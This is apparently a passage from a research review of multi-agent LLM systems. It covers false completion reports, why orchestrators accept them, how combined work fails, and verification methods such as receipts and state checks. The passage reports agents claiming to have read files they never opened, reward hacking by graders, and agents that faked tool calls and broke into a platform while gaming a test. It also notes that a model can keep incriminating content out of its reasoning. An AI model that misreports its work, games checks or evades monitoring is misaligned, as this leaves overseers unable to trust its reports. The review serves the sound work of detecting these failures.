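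The most direct support is OpenAI's explanation for false claims by o3, its 2025 reasoning model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that the company attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues report a related result for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. This shows that rewarding apparent success can teach a model to claim success, though Qwen-AgentWorld was predicting tool outputs rather than reporting on its own work.

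False reports could also arise even if training never rewarded them. If training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work before reporting it done, training never distinguishes finishing the work from saying it is finished. The difference appears only later, when a task is tedious and the model reports it done without finishing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* proposes both explanations but doesn't test them. Researchers could test them by training otherwise identical models with and without penalties for false claims, then comparing their reports on the same tasks.

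### Do newer models do better?

Developers now track this behaviour in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags also cover other behaviours, and a mistaken claim of completion might not count as severe, so the figure doesn't show whether false completion claims became less common.

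An outside test that gives every model the same tasks is easier to interpret. In its main experiment, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. Every set fitted within the models' context limits. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it disclosed it. In the table below, the middle two columns add up to the share of misleading reports.

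| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |

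Greater capability did not make the reports more honest within either family. Opus 5 disclosed gaps most often, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models came after OpenAI had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks to address o3's false claims. That training may have helped on impossible tasks, but 93.6% of the GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. The review tasks were designed to make thorough review demanding, so these rates do not represent everyday use.

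Newer models fail less often, so they have fewer occasions to make a false report. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37%, but stopping before the service had recovered was the main fault in similar shares of their failures, 27% for Astra and 30% for Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of runs and Opus 5 passed 36%, but the share of failures with this main fault was higher for Opus 5.5, at 32% compared with 25%. Tang and colleagues studied logs running to April 2026 and found that problems per user message became rarer over time, while misreporting grew as a share of those problems. That growth was not statistically significant when they analyzed agents in code editors and on the command line separately.

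### Honest error and knowing misstatement

An honest error and a knowing misstatement can produce the same sentence. The misstatement is knowing if the agent had information that its claim was false and used it. Session records can show what information reached the agent's context, but usually not how the agent interpreted it. Even the broader causes are hard to recover from logs, and Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48% of the misreporting episodes.

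The 11 false reports in the stress test look like honest errors, since the last check had passed. A claim to have read an unopened file is harder to explain as an honest error, because the agent's record of tool calls contradicts it. Still, the agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* deliberately makes no inference about intent.

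In *AgentSWE*, two of the unsupported reports contradicted feedback or audits that the agent had already seen. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved, one round after a judge had reported no matching citations. This is stronger evidence of a knowing misstatement, but Qwen3.6 could have changed the program after the judge's report and wrongly assumed that the change had worked.

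Forged records are much harder to explain as mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. It found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so their situation was very different from that of a worker that tests a plugin badly and says it works.

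A model's written reasoning might reveal whether it knew a claim was false. But OpenAI warns that Astra can control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the reasoning contains nothing incriminating, that is therefore weak evidence that a false claim was an honest mistake.

All nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests a bias, since unbiased carelessness should sometimes make finished work sound unfinished. But an admission that something is missing is harder to disprove than a claim that everything works, so some errors in the other direction may have gone undetected. Even if the bias is real, it may come from overconfidence rather than dishonesty, since both would produce errors in the same direction.

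## Why does the orchestrator accept the report?

An orchestrator can easily accept a false completion report because nothing in its context contradicts the report. The harness marks a worker as finished when the worker stops normally, and the worker's summary is often the only description of the work the orchestrator reads. The orchestrator could inspect the work directly, but one purpose of using workers is to keep that detail out of its context.

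### One report's path through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes how reports get from one agent to another. Suppose the worker that failed to book the meeting room had been running in Claude Code.

1. The orchestrator starts the worker with a tool call. By default the worker runs in the background, so the harness immediately returns the status "async_launched" and the orchestrator carries on.
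2. The payment fails, but the worker ends its run with the message "Done, $950".
3. The harness scans the message for text that imitates its own tags or the markers of a conversation turn, since a web page the worker read could have planted instructions for the orchestrator. The scan may add a backslash or a warning line, but it never removes or rewords anything. "Done, $950" passes unchanged.
4. The harness delivers the message to the orchestrator as a completion notification and marks the worker as done in the task list.
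5. The orchestrator reads the message and may summarise it again for the user.

No step in this sequence compares the message with the venue's booking record. If the orchestrator needs the result before it can continue, its tool call waits for the worker and returns the status "completed", also without checking that record.

Anthropic has fixed several faults in how Claude Code tracks a worker's status. Before version 2.1.199, the orchestrator could receive the text of a service error as if it were the worker's findings. Before version 2.1.211, the orchestrator sometimes gave the user results for a background worker that hadn't finished or written a report.

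Other coding agents collect reports in similar ways. OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Subagents*, describes an orchestrator that waits for all the results it requested and then gives the user one consolidated response. Li and colleagues write that the orchestrator in Kimi Code launches a batch of workers, waits for them to finish and receives an ordered report.

Codex also has an experimental mode that gives each row of a spreadsheet to a separate worker. Each worker must call a reporting tool exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if the worker exits without calling it. A developer can require every report to contain certain fields. The room worker would then have to fill in a "reserved" field, but it could still enter the wrong value.

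### How finished subtasks become a finished parent

In earlier systems such as Magentic-One (2024), a single orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results, using feedback from its agents to manage progress. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs between two layers. A planner divides a question into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask at the bottom of the tree gets its own manager, which sends workers to research the answer or verify it, then returns a summary, an outcome and references to the evidence.

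When all the subtasks under a parent have returned, a language model combines their results into a result for the parent. This repeats up the tree until the root produces the final answer.

The system records separately whether a subtask has ended and whether it succeeded. A subtask is "completed" when its manager returns a result, even if the question is still open. Its outcome is "resolved" if the evidence supports a complete answer, and "exhausted_unresolved" if a decisive fact is still missing. Deng and colleagues say that results move up the tree under "AND semantics", but this AND only requires every subtask to have ended, whereas a logical AND requires every part to be true.

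An honest report that the card was declined would therefore count as completed, and the system would assemble the trip and record that the room is missing. This is safer than a single "done" flag, because the planner can see the gap and try dividing the goal differently. But a model still judges the outcome from what the workers reported, so a convincing false report could also lead to "resolved".

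| Status | When it applies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Completed" in Claude Code | The worker has returned its final message | Whether the message is true |
| No missing-report error in a Codex batch | The worker has called the reporting tool | Whether the reported values are right |
| "Completed" in HTN-Orchestrate | Work on the subtask has ended | Whether the question was answered |
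| "Resolved" in HTN-Orchestrate | A model judges that the evidence supports a complete answer | Whether the evidence and the judgement are right |

### Coordination and verification

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes coordination from verification, and the distinction applies to most of this table. Coordination establishes that an agent followed the protocol and reached a declared end state, while verification establishes that its output is correct, sufficient and what the user wanted. In their view, an orchestrator that only coordinates is not defective, but problems start when a person or program treats the end state as proof that the work is right.

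The paper illustrates this with a short program that decides whether a session is complete. It requires the word "COMPLETE" in the agent's output, no open tasks and at least two confirmations. The confirmations show only that the agent repeated its claim. A worker that mistakenly reports booking a room will probably report it again. A second program accepts any output that contains the text "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test. Both programs are schematic, and the paper contains no measurements of how often real systems work this way.

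Romanchuk and Bondar also cite their earlier work on "semantic laundering", in which a claim gains unearned credibility by crossing a tool boundary. This could well happen to completion reports. When Claude Code's orchestrator waits for a worker, the report comes back as a tool result, just as a file's contents or a command's output would. An orchestrator that treats all tool results as observations would give the worker's opinion the same weight as a bank's record of the payment. Testing this would require giving models the same claim through different channels and comparing how often they accepted it.

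The paper mainly argues that when agents write code faster than human reviewers can understand it, the reviewers keep approving changes but rely on signals such as a passing test suite. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests can make this worse, because reviewers with no extra time will look at the signals instead of the code. The tests are still useful for catching the faults they cover.

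An orchestrator faces a similar imbalance when 20 workers report at once. A developer can give it more time and computing power more easily than a human reviewer can expand their attention, but the orchestrator is still limited by its context.

### The cost of looking

OpenAI's companion guide, also titled *Subagents*, warns that filling the main conversation with logs and command output buries useful information and worsens the model's performance as less relevant detail accumulates. It therefore recommends that workers return summaries.

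The compression can be severe. In HTN-Orchestrate, a subtask receives at most 6,000 characters about each earlier subtask it depends on, and at most 24,000 in total. On a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the system launched an average of 23 workers per question, and each worker could take up to 70 turns.

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a session in Claude Code with four workers changing a codebase. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and he agreed. The tool returned one worker's full transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, instead of a short status update. The same thing happened at a second check.

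When Garg asked the orchestrator to assess the session, it judged that these checks had used more tokens than the duplicated effort of running four workers. He had no token counts for individual calls and treats that ranking as a hypothesis. His more general point, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is that the transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context after the checks were over and took up some of its attention on every later turn.

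Garg's remedy was a standing instruction not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. This is sensible for a progress check, but an orchestrator that applied it to finished work would have only the report to judge it by.

The number of tokens an orchestrator needs for inspection depends heavily on what it inspects. Suppose each of four workers produces a 40,000-token transcript and a 500-token report. Reading all the reports takes 2,000 tokens, and reading all the transcripts takes 160,000. Querying the venue's booking system might take 300, and the result would be better evidence than the transcript because it shows whether the reservation exists now.

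Claude Code also provides ways to check a worker's history without reading the whole transcript. It stores each worker's transcript in a separate file, so an orchestrator that can read the file could search it for the payment service's response. The orchestrator can also resume a finished worker, with its full history, and ask for evidence that the room is booked. This keeps the transcript out of the orchestrator's context, but the answer is another report from the same worker.

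A manager can instead send a second worker to check the first, which uses more computing power but little of the orchestrator's context. HTN-Orchestrate's managers are instructed to do this before they accept an answer. Deng and colleagues also tested a version without managers, where one researcher handled each subtask and its report went straight to the step that writes the subtask's result.

| | With managers | One researcher per subtask |
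|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 200 | 184 | 179 |
| Workers launched per question, average | 23.2 | 6.1 |
| Time per question, median | 25 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Questions on which the planner started again with a new division | 35 | 64 |

The version with managers used nearly four times as many workers to answer five more questions correctly. It got 12 questions right that the simpler version missed, and missed 7 that the simpler version got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simpler version also couldn't send several researchers after the same answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking reports. The last row suggests that accepting the first report doesn't always save work, since the planner then had to start again almost twice as often.

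### Checking some of the result and accepting all of it

Some orchestrators check the work and still accept too much. In one of the 18 cases that Li and colleagues labelled as unverified global completion, Kimi Code had to rebuild part of bidict, a Python package for two-way lookup tables, in JavaScript. Four workers wrote separate modules and the orchestrator combined them.

A command-line program produces ordinary output, error messages on a separate stream, and an exit code that indicates whether it succeeded. The orchestrator checked the ordinary output and the exit codes but not the error stream. It declared the task complete even though it already had information that the new program simplified its error messages and handled command-line arguments differently from the original.

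Suppose the original program rejects a duplicate entry with a detailed explanation on the error stream, while the new one prints only "error" there. If both print nothing else and end with the same exit code, the orchestrator's check finds no difference between them, because it doesn't compare the error stream, where one of the known shortcuts would have shown up.

The workers' reports may all have been accurate in this case. The orchestrator had also run the combined program and learned of two departures from the original, so more information about the workers might not have changed its decision. It needed to compare what it already knew with what the user had asked for. Li and colleagues' label doesn't show whether the finished program was wrong, though.

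An accurate failure signal also helps only if the orchestrator acts on it. In another run, Claude Code assigned a worker to look for inputs that would break a program's argument handling. A rate limit interrupted the worker, and the orchestrator neither restarted it nor took over the search before time ran out. The program passed 147 of its 148 official tests.

Orchestrators can also use workers' results critically. When Codex had to rebuild unidecode, a package that converts text to plain ASCII characters, its workers produced implementations based on two different versions of the original. The orchestrator compared them and chose the newer version's tables, and the result passed more tests than Codex's solo attempt. Having two different answers gave the orchestrator a reason to look more closely, which a single report of success does not. Li and colleagues chose such examples from runs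 in which using workers had helped, so we can't tell from them how often orchestrators do this.

### Measuring how often false reports get through

The 18 cases can't show what share of false reports orchestrators accept. Calculating that requires the total number of false reports orchestrators received, including those they caught, but Li and colleagues counted coordination failures instead.

Researchers could test directly whether an orchestrator can tell a false report from an accurate one by running the same task twice up to the point where a worker returns, then giving the orchestrator an accurate report in one run and a false one in the other. The false report should resemble real misreports, with mostly genuine work and one unsupported claim, because an absurd report would be too easy to reject. The accurate report is just as important because, without it, an orchestrator that rejects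 everything would get a perfect score. Stojanovska and colleagues found that some orchestrators rejected correct answers, so this is a real risk.

Such an experiment should also vary whether the orchestrator can check the claim. If it has no access to the booking system, accepting a false report of a reservation may be weak evidence about its judgement. If it has access but doesn't check, a developer could try instructing it to, or have the harness query the system automatically.

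The full HTN-Orchestrate system got 16 of the 200 questions wrong, which gives a rough idea of how often a careful system finishes with a wrong answer, although neither Li and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues planted false reports. In eight of those 16, the system never started over with a new division of the question, so it either accepted a wrong answer as resolved or ran out of its budget for the question. Where it accepted a wrong answer, the mistake could have come from a worker's report or from the model that combined the reports.

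## Why do correct parts fail when they are combined?

Even if every completion report is true when the worker sends it, the merged result can miss the goal. Workers can jointly exceed a limit that none of them controls, or build on assumptions that cannot all be true. One worker can overwrite another's output, or a later change can make a finished result incorrect.

Three of the experiments below come from a single-author preprint by Heng, who works at the company Tote AI. All three use one model, GPT-6 Sol, with 5 to 40 runs per arrangement. Heng repeated a different study, about hidden facts, on two Claude models, but nobody appears to have repeated these three. He has promised to release the code and run records but had not done so when he wrote the paper.

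### A shared limit that nobody owns

In the first experiment, teams with TeamBench's three roles shared a limit of 20 commands. Heng ran each arrangement five times. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When the harness blocked every command after the 20th, no team exceeded it.

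Five runs are too few to estimate how often teams exceed the limit, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to nearly 100%. Enforcement was certain to work, because the program refuses the 21st command. The test with a live count is more informative. Heng's proof about shared budgets doesn't cover it, because the proof concerns agents that check only their own use, and these agents could see the total. Two agents issuing commands at the same moment might explain an overrun of one or two, but is unlikely to explain an overrun of nine. The agents probably treated the limit as one consideration among several and judged another command worth running.

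Enforcement means making one component, here the harness, responsible for the limit and able to refuse an action. It did not measurably slow the teams down. Their average score for partial progress was 0.874, versus 0.860 for ordinary teams, even though the harness refused between 1 and 32 commands per run. However, staying within the limit was not enough to finish the job, and only two of the five enforced runs met every requirement.

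Building the right guard takes the most effort. In Heng's first attempt, the guard monitored a ledger inside the task instead of the commands. This guard made no difference, and teams used 22 to 67 commands when the limit was 20.

Quotas also worked. With 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier, no team exceeded the command limit, and four of five runs met every requirement. This doesn't show that quotas work better than a shared count, because the runs with a shared count had to pass an extra check on the team's sign-off. Like the travel quotas, these quotas are inflexible.

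With a shared count, the worker that asks last is the one refused. On the business trip, a harness that controlled the $3,000 would have allowed the $1,100 flight and the $1,050 hotel, then refused the $950 room because only $850 was left. The room worker would then have had to find something cheaper, or the orchestrator would have had to cancel a booking.

### Links that agree in pairs

Heng's second experiment concerns vocabulary matching, in which a system lists which terms in different organisations' vocabularies mean the same thing. Suppose one vocabulary distinguishes "author" from "author of a paper". One worker links "author" to "writer" in a second vocabulary, another links "writer" to "contributor" in a third, and a third worker links "contributor" back to "author of a paper". Each link is plausible, but together they equate two terms that the first vocabulary keeps separate, which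 Heng calls an identity collision.

He took 40 sets of candidate links from a public matching contest, each containing a possible collision of this kind. A single agent that saw all the candidates left no collisions. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies and a program merged their answers, collisions remained in 9 of the 40 merges. In the other 31, the agents had rejected at least one link in the chain. Checking each pair separately caught none of the nine, but a check that followed links through the whole network found them all and raised no false alarms on 20 sets without conflicts.

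Heng chose sets that could go wrong, so 9 in 40 is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. He also examined the complete sets of links that matching programs had submitted to the contest between 2018 and 2024, and 23 of 45 contained a collision that no pairwise check could find. These were ordinary submissions, though not necessarily the work of LLM agents. A collision is a warning rather than proof of an error, because two names in one vocabulary may mean the same thing.

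Repairing the collisions slightly reduced accuracy. The harness sent each faulty chain to every agent that had contributed a link, and each agent removed its own link. They deleted 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, although one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough. The average F1 score, which combines the share of the system's links that were correct with the share of correct links it found, fell from 0.796 to 0.774. Giving one agent the whole chain and letting it decide what to delete might avoid this, but Heng has not yet tested it.

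Running the two parts of python-fsutil together exposed their mismatch at once, but the merged vocabularies would have caused no such error.

### Files that workers share

One agent can overwrite another's correct work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two agents that read the same file, improve different functions in it and each write the whole file back. The second write erases the first agent's work, and neither agent receives an error. Databases have long had this problem, but language models make it worse because they may take minutes between reading a file and writing it, during which other agents can change the file many times.

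Li and colleagues describe a run in which a worker and the orchestrator wrote to the same output directory, and the worker replaced the orchestrator's files. The worker's versions of the main source file and the build settings used a different arrangement of modules.

Workers can also interfere with each other's tests. While Claude Code was rebuilding clog-cli, a tool that produces change logs, two workers used the same temporary directory, /tmp/t1. One had put files there to test Markdown output. The other, testing JSON output, deleted the directory and created its own, and the first unknowingly continued with the wrong files. Even if its tests had then passed, they would not have shown that the Markdown output worked. Another worker replaced the machine's copy of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, so later commands in that run used the altered version. Li and colleagues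 counted 54 cases of this kind of contamination.

In seven more cases, an agent changed the work after verification, so the verification report could be accurate but describe a version the user never received. A harness can guard against this by recording which version passed and repeating the check if the files change, though some tests will then run twice.

The usual remedy for overwriting is to give each worker an isolated workspace with its own copy of the files and have the orchestrator merge the copies later. Yang, Li and colleagues cite results from a system called CAID, which scored 63.3% with isolated workspaces and 55.5% without them. A single agent scored 57.2%, so the team did better only when its members had separate copies.

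Isolation postpones conflicts until the merge, where some are hard to see. Git can detect that two workers edited the same lines. But if one worker renames a function while another writes new code in a different file that calls it by its old name, Git merges the changes without reporting a conflict and the program breaks. Isolation also doesn't work for things that cannot be copied, such as a live database or a hotel's last free room.

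Another option is to let only one worker change each file. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the popular agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't enforce this, and they detect conflicts only afterwards, if at all. The orchestrator also has to assign the files in advance, but it's often unclear which files a subtask will change until a worker has started it.

### Results that stop being true

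Single ownership doesn't protect a worker from changes to information it has already read. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded an example on a live cluster, a group of machines running an online service. A faulty update had left three programs on the wrong version. Agent A had to find and repair them, while Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, geo, running the same version as the original.

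| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the programs that need repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the trial copy with that version |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs geo and the other two programs |

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the faulty version. A's closing check had listed the new copy, but A decided it was outside the task. No alarm would have gone off until the next release sent real users to the copy. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. These agents had separate requests and no common orchestrator, but two workers under one orchestrator could fail in the same way. The two agents also changed different programs, so giving every program an owner would not have helped.

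Heng tested a harsher case, in which something undoes a finished change. He used a simulated phone company where an agent changes customers' accounts. In three tasks, his program silently reversed a change that the agent had already made. The benchmark's own grader then scored 15 runs of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added checks | 0.00 |
| Policy checks at the time of each call | 0.07 |
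| Harness that also monitors completed changes | 1.00 |

The checks at each call couldn't help, because every call was valid when the agent made it. The monitoring harness sent one notice that the change no longer held, and the agent redid the change in all 15 runs.

This large gap partly reflects the design, since only one arrangement told the agent that anything had happened. Heng accepts that any program that kept monitoring the completed change would do as well. The 15 runs also came from only three tasks, and because he caused the reversals himself, they don't indicate how often finished work is reversed in practice. They do show that an agent that believes it has finished has little reason to check its work again.

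In two other tasks, a figure changed after the agent had read it. When the only checks were those at each call, the agent acted on the old figure in all 10 runs. The benchmark still gave all 10 runs full marks, which shows that a benchmark can miss this kind of failure altogether.

### The price of catching changes

A version check at commit, when a change takes effect, catches outdated information. The harness records the version of everything a worker reads. Just before applying the worker's change, it checks whether any of those items has a newer version. If one does, the harness rejects the change and the worker must reread the information. In Heng's two tasks with changing figures, this prevented all actions based on outdated information.

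To give a full guarantee, the harness must record everything that influenced the worker, including a price it read five turns earlier. This is difficult when agents search whole projects and run arbitrary commands. Lyu and colleagues report that *S-Bus*, which reconstructs what agents have read from their network traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks.

A refusal can also waste a lot of work. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, running each pair ten times per method. With locks, an agent reserves whatever it reads or changes, and others must wait. With version checks, an agent whose information is out of date starts over. In CoAgent, their own system, an agent receives a notice of what changed and repairs only the affected part.

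| Method | Time for the trial-copy case | Right result in that case? | Average speed over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes | 1.00 |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes | 1.04 |
| Version checks with a full restart | 63.7 seconds | Yes | 0.93 |
| Notices and repair | 32.8 seconds | Yes | 1.4 |

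Without coordination, only 13% of all runs ended correctly. Locks removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel, because the agents read so widely that they kept blocking each other. Version checks with full restarts were slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. This method would do better on tasks that seldom conflict, because restarts would be rarer.

Notices kept most of the speed but used about 15% more tokens. In the trial-copy case, agent B learned that geo's version had changed and corrected that one setting without rebuilding the copy. The method depends on the agent recognising which changes matter, and in 5 of 100 runs the agent misjudged this. Developers, or an agent that builds tools for them, must also specify what each tool reads and changes, and how to undo its changes. CoAgent holds actions that can't be undone, such as sending an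 email or a payment, until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

CoAgent's notices can reopen work that an agent had already finished. An orchestrator could do the same with subtasks if it recorded what each one depended on. If the airline moved the traveller's flight from 18:00 to 23:30 after the hotel worker had reported, the orchestrator would mark the hotel subtask unfinished until somebody had compared the new time with the desk's hours. The drawback is that agents repeat work, and two agents whose results depend on each other can keep reopening each other's subtasks indefinitely. CoAgent prevents such loops by sending notices only from agents earlier in the order to later ones.

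### A merge that never began

Merging and repair also need time at the end of a run. When Kimi Code rebuilt seqtk, the orchestrator started its 20 workers 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute run. It planned to combine and test their work after all of them had returned, but it assumed that workers could run for two hours, three times the limit for the entire task.

Two workers reported completion, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes. The orchestrator did nothing with their results because it was still waiting for the other 18 when the deadline cut them off. Five of those 18 had already written their source files but had not reported. Kimi Code submitted a program that built but lacked some of seqtk's commands, including "seq", and failed most of the tests.

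Li and colleagues attribute the failure to waiting for the full batch, which left no time to check the available code, fill the gaps or test the whole. Most of the parts were unfinished, so merging them could not have fixed everything. But the orchestrator could have set a cut-off at, for example, 30 minutes and used the last ten to write the missing commands itself, although some workers would have lost useful time. Codex avoids part of the problem by delivering each worker's result separately, so its orchestrator can start testing the first one while the others are still working.

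## What do checks at each handoff catch?

A handoff check can catch a failed subtask that its worker reported as successful, as long as the check relies on something other than that report. It can also stop an incomplete result before another worker builds on it. It can't catch a fault that appears only when the subtasks' results are combined, such as a total that is too high.

A handoff check has four parts. For the meeting room, they might be:

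| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| A criterion written before the work starts | A confirmed room for the right date, under $1,200 |
| Evidence the worker cannot simply assert | The venue's booking record, which the harness reads itself |
| A test of that evidence | Compare the record's status, date and price with the criterion |
| A rule for what follows a failure | Try another card, then another venue, then tell the orchestrator |

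A criterion written in advance can also prevent mistakes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent. The plain-text request omits the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with a required airport field, the booking agent would have found the field empty and asked for the airport.

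A check can produce strong evidence that isn't relevant to the goal. *Channel Fracture* (2026) describes three levels of checking, each requiring more resources than the last. At the first level, the agent checks its own output for missing fields. At the second, the system produces records such as logs and hashes (short codes that change if a file's contents change). At the third, another agent or a person reviews the content. A hash could prove that the message "Done, $950" reached the orchestrator unaltered, but it would provide no information about the room.

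### A receipt for every claim

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination for agents that use tools to answer questions. It relies on three records. The contract, which the agent doesn't write, lists the required answers, the subjects and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. The ledger holds a receipt for each tool call, including the result and whether the call succeeded. The certificate, which the agent submits, gives each answer, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

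An ordinary program then checks the certificate:

1. It confirms that the certificate refers to this task and this ledger.
2. It looks for missing answers, forbidden extras and conflicting records.
3. It confirms that every cited receipt exists and records a successful, validated call.
4. It compares the number of receipts, and the subjects and dates they cover, with the contract.
5. It confirms that the contract allows the calculation.
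6. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's answer.

If any test fails, the program returns "continue" with a reason. It returns "complete" only if every required answer passes.

Liu claims "relative soundness" for this procedure. If the contract lists everything required for completion and the ledger records the tool calls faithfully, then an accepted certificate contains every required answer, and each answer is supported by valid receipts and can be recalculated from them. This follows directly from the tests, but it does not guarantee anything about the world outside the ledger. The room worker would have failed the third test because its payment receipt recorded a failure. If the payment service had wrongly recorded a success, the certificate would have passed.

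In simulated data tasks, Liu started 66 runs without some evidence that the agent could still collect. An existing controller stopped too early in 40 of them, while Evidence-Carrying Termination never did. Across all 132 runs, including those that started with all the evidence, Evidence-Carrying Termination reached a supported answer only slightly more often than the controller (97 runs versus 92). The counts imply that its other 35 runs ended without an accepted answer, so its main benefit was to expose failures that would otherwise have been reported as completions.

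Liu also removed individual tests and ran the checker on fixed examples. Without the test for missing answers, it accepted all 36 incomplete certificates. Without the repeated calculation, it accepted all 36 altered values. Removing the test for successful calls did not let any more faults through, because other tests caught them. These results favour the method because Liu designed most of the faults to break rules that the checker enforces. All the tasks were synthetic, and the agents used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

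### Reading the state of the service

A successful call doesn't always mean that its effect has happened. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) studies this problem using execution-grounded service-level agreements. A service-level agreement is a promise about a service that states how to measure whether the provider has kept it. Here the promise covers the agent's task and requires a stated condition to hold in the service by a deadline.

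The study used a live storage service spread over several sites. Agents running on seven models had to copy a file to a named site or delete one from every site within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session read the service's state every three seconds. It accepted a completion only if a read had shown the required condition holding by the deadline, and it never counted a failed read as success.

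Orzechowski and colleagues compared this rule with four others on the same recorded runs. In a second set of copying runs, they delayed each transfer by 35 seconds, so no file could arrive in time even though calls succeeded and the service appeared healthy. Each column in the table covers 56 runs.

| What decides completion | False completions, healthy copying | Good runs not accepted, healthy copying | False completions, delayed copying | False completions, deletion |
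|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Successful calls and service health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One read of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Reading the state once removed nearly all the false completions in healthy copying, although agents had already read information back from the service before 20 of the 21 false reports. Six times, the agent saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five times, it took a successfully submitted transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it mistook a folder's total size for the file's. In most of the other cases, the file did arrive, but too late.

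Deletions were harder to judge from a single read, which accepted 9 of the 16 runs that missed their goal. A deletion has to take effect at every site, and the service's data and status signals can change at different times. Some of the nine may also have finished after the deadline but before the agent reported. The transcript reader accepted no deletions, including the 40 that met their goal.

The rule based on repeated reads scores perfectly in this comparison because it defines which runs succeeded. Better evidence comes from new runs in which the rule controlled completion. It accepted 109 of 112 copying runs, some after a second attempt, and later readings contradicted none of those acceptances. The rule can still detect only the failures its condition tests for. For copies, it compared file sizes, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed.

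In another test, telling the agent the exact target, condition and deadline reduced missed goals from 23 of 56 runs to 8. The agent still reported success in six of those eight, so its reports remained untrustworthy.

### Tests written by the planner

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes these criteria while it divides the task. The planner gives each subtask named inputs and outputs and a set of tests. Some tests are short Python programs, for example to check that a result is a positive number. Others are written instructions for a reviewing model, for example to confirm that a summary mentions an indictment.

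A result must pass every test for its subtask. If it fails, the worker receives the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts over, with a default limit of five rounds.

One competition problem asked for a value of x that does not solve the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The worker proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. A general reviewer accepted both values because it received only the result of the previous step and never tested −2 in the whole equation. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the step and written a program that tested the answer and rejected −2.

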